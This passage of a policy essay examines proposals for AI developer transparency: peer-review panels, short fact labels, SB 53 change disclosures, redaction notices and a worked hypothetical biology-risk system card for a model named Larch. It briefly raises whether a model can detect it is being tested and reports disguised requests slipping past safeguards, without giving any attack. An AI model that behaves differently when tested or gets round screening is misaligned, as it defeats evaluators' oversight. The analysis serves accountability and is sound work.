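Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that stays below a weapons threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. A panel reads the prompts and accepts the developer's claim with three caveats. The AI that graded the answers disagreed with human graders about 8% of the time, the test left out software tools that might have helped the model, and nobody checked whether the model could detect that it was being tested. The developer also reports 90 days of use without an escalation in incidents, which it may mention as context but not as evidence that the model is safe.

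A weakness of the proposal is that NeurIPS has no authority over the system cards companies publish on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true for research papers, but companies cannot delay a launch for months to wait for reviewers. The panel would also start with at most five papers a year, which would take 200 to 300 hours of members' time.

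The proposal would give academics like its four Oxford authors more influence, since academics would make up much of the panel. Its best idea is that a company should make a smaller claim when nobody outside it can examine the evidence, and developers could adopt that now, without a panel. For example, unless outside reviewers have seen which hardened systems GPT-6 Astra broke into, "several systems in our tests" would be better supported than "many."

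### Short "model facts" labels

In *AI Model Facts*, Perault proposes a much shorter format. Developers would publish a fact sheet with the model's release date, training data cutoff date and supported languages, the company's headquarters location, a link to its terms of service and perhaps the model's scores on well-established tests. The proposal comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, and Perault argues that longer disclosures would burden startups more than large companies.

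Some of the suggested fields could help users. Someone who knows that the training data ends in April, for example, won't expect the model to name the winner of a championship held in June. But the fields don't cover hazards or safeguards. They overlap with the basic part of SB 53's transparency report, which also lists the release date and supported languages. The burden on startups is a weak argument against the rest of that report, because only developers with more than $500 million in revenue have to summarize their risk assessments.

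Perault's constitutional argument is more serious. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement is not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court blocked two California disclosure laws for online platforms partly because they required companies to give subjective opinions. Perault thinks a requirement that developers predict harms could fail for the same reason.

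If courts agree, a law that required measured results, such as "the model answered 132 of 200 questions correctly," might be legally safer than one that required a company to rate its own catastrophic risk, because a rating such as "the risk is low" is a judgment rather than a fact. Measured results also stay accurate longer when companies change their scales, which is another reason to use them on a label. Experiments on short formats suggest that the choice of facts would matter more than the layout.

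### A duty to list every changed commitment

Zhu proposes a duty to list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text. Under SB 53, a developer can justify a revision in general terms without identifying the individual promises it dropped.

SB 53's justification duty has not obviously helped so far. By the stricter of Zhu's measures, companies failed to fully announce 60% of material changes in revisions made before the law took effect and 67% in later ones. The comparison covers only eight revisions, which is too few to show whether the law had an effect.

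A developer could meet most of the proposed duty with little effort by publishing a marked-up copy of the text, but it would still need to point out which edits matter. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic fully announced only three in its version history and changelog.

Zhu, a researcher at Oxford, has no obvious commercial stake in the proposal. The practical difficulty is deciding which changes are material, a term SB 53 does not define. Companies will probably call fewer changes material than their critics do.

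### What developers withhold, and how to say so

Publishing every detail of a biological test could be dangerous. Developers have good reason to withhold the questions, the correct answers and the prompts that got past a safeguard. They may also withhold the names of products with unpatched security flaws. Charnock and colleagues warn that information about safety classifiers could help attackers find weaknesses in them. Publishing questions can also spoil a test, because the answers may end up in later models' training data.

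Other details are only commercially sensitive. For example, the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can help a rival work out the model's size and design. This may be a fair reason for secrecy, but a company should not present that secrecy as protection against terrorism.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose. A black rectangle labeled "security" does not tell readers much. A more useful notice might read:

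> We have withheld the 200 questions and the scoring guide because they describe work with dangerous viruses. An outside evaluator has read them. Readers cannot check from this document whether the questions are hard enough.

The notice describes the missing material, states who has seen it, and identifies which conclusion readers have to take on trust. It does not name a virus or a laboratory step. A notice that read "We have removed the model's improved method for growing virus X" would reveal too much, even with the method blacked out.

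The pattern of redactions can also reveal results. If a company publishes biological scores when they are low and withholds them when they are high, readers can infer from a missing score that the result was high. Companies can avoid this by deciding before each test which fields they will always publish and which they will always withhold. For example, they could always withhold the questions and publish the number of questions, the score and the threshold. If even the score is too sensitive, they should withhold it every time.

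Readers still need someone to check that a redaction is justified. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors inspect the secret material, give full reports to company boards and sometimes regulators, and publish redacted versions. It also proposes that audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a company changes its model. Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that test or audit AI systems and could get more work if companies adopted the plan. That is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but secret evidence remains hard for the public to check.

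### A hypothetical example in both channels

In this hypothetical example, a developer wants to know whether its model, Larch, could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer asks Larch 200 written questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses, and Larch answers 132 (66%) correctly.

Another 200 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error, the usual estimate of this uncertainty, is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 200), or about 3.3 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 73%. Larch's score of 66% is below the developer's 70% threshold for "High" capability, but the interval includes 70%, so the developer treats the model as High.

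The system card could contain this entry:

| Field | Technical entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Biological weapons, safety framework version 2 |
| Version tested | Release version of Larch, with safeguards turned off |
| Sample | 200 written questions, one attempt each |
| Score | 132 correct (66%) |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval of 59% to 73%; we do not know how well written answers predict laboratory success |
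| Threshold for High | 70%, the average score of 20 specialists on the same questions |
| Classification | We are treating Larch as High because we cannot rule out that it meets the threshold; a laboratory study could change this |
| Safeguard result | With safeguards on, 15 of 500 disguised requests got through (3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5% to 4.5%) |
| Withheld | Questions, scoring guide and disguised requests, because they could help an attacker; an outside evaluator has read them |

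The launch post has room for 60 words on the subject:

> With the safeguards off, Larch correctly answered 66% of test questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses, while specialists averaged 70%. Written tests may not predict laboratory success. We cannot rule out that Larch could help someone make a biological weapon, so we screen requests. The screening missed 15 of 500 disguised test requests. The system card has the full results.

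This version leaves out the confidence intervals and the word "High." It keeps the number of requests that got through, because "we screen requests" alone could suggest the screening always works.

The advertisement gets one line:

> Larch answers biology questions, and we screen requests for signs of weapons development.

The developer can substantiate both halves of that sentence. The claim "Blocks 97% of bioweapon attacks" would be much riskier, because the figure comes from 500 requests that testers wrote, and real attackers may be better or worse at disguising their requests.

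Six months later, the developer publishes version 3 of its framework. It renames the category to "Life-science misuse" and raises the threshold to 80%, the score of the best specialist in the group. Larch has not changed, and nobody has repeated the test. The whole confidence interval is now below the threshold, so the developer no longer classifies Larch as High.

| Statement | Still accurate? | What the developer should do |
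|---|---|---|
| "132 correct (66%)" | Yes | Leave it |
| "Specialists averaged 70%" | Yes | Leave it |
| "Biological weapons, safety framework version 2" | Only as a record | Add the new name, version and date |
| "Threshold for High: 70%" | Only under version 2 | Show both thresholds and the reason for each |
| "We are treating Larch as High" | No | Give the classification under both versions |
| "We cannot rule out that it could help someone make a biological weapon" | Probably | Keep it unless there is new evidence about the model |
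| "We screen requests" | Only if the screening continues | Correct the launch post and the advertisement on the day it stops |

The sentence about what the developer cannot rule out is the easiest to get wrong. Moving the threshold changes Larch's classification, but it isn't evidence of whether the model can help someone make a weapon, so deleting the warning because Larch is no longer High would mislead readers. The developer would have a good reason to rewrite the sentence if the laboratory study had shown that Larch's answers did not help people.

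The advertisement mentions neither the category nor the threshold, so it remains accurate after the revision. But a developer that lowers a model's classification below High may also stop the screening as unnecessary, which would make the advertisement false.

If the developer had instead lowered the threshold to 55%, the whole interval would be above it. The developer would then have to revise the system card to state that Larch meets the test threshold for High, and remove the description of the classification as a precaution. The launch statement and the advertisement would not need to change.

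Under SB 53, a large developer would have to justify the higher threshold within 30 days. "We have updated our biological threshold to reflect the latest science" might be enough. An entry that met Zhu's proposed duty would be more useful:

> Version 3 renames "Biological weapons" as "Life-science misuse" and raises the threshold for High from 70% to 80%. This weakens our earlier commitment. We treated Larch as High under version 2, but with the same test score it is below High under version 3.
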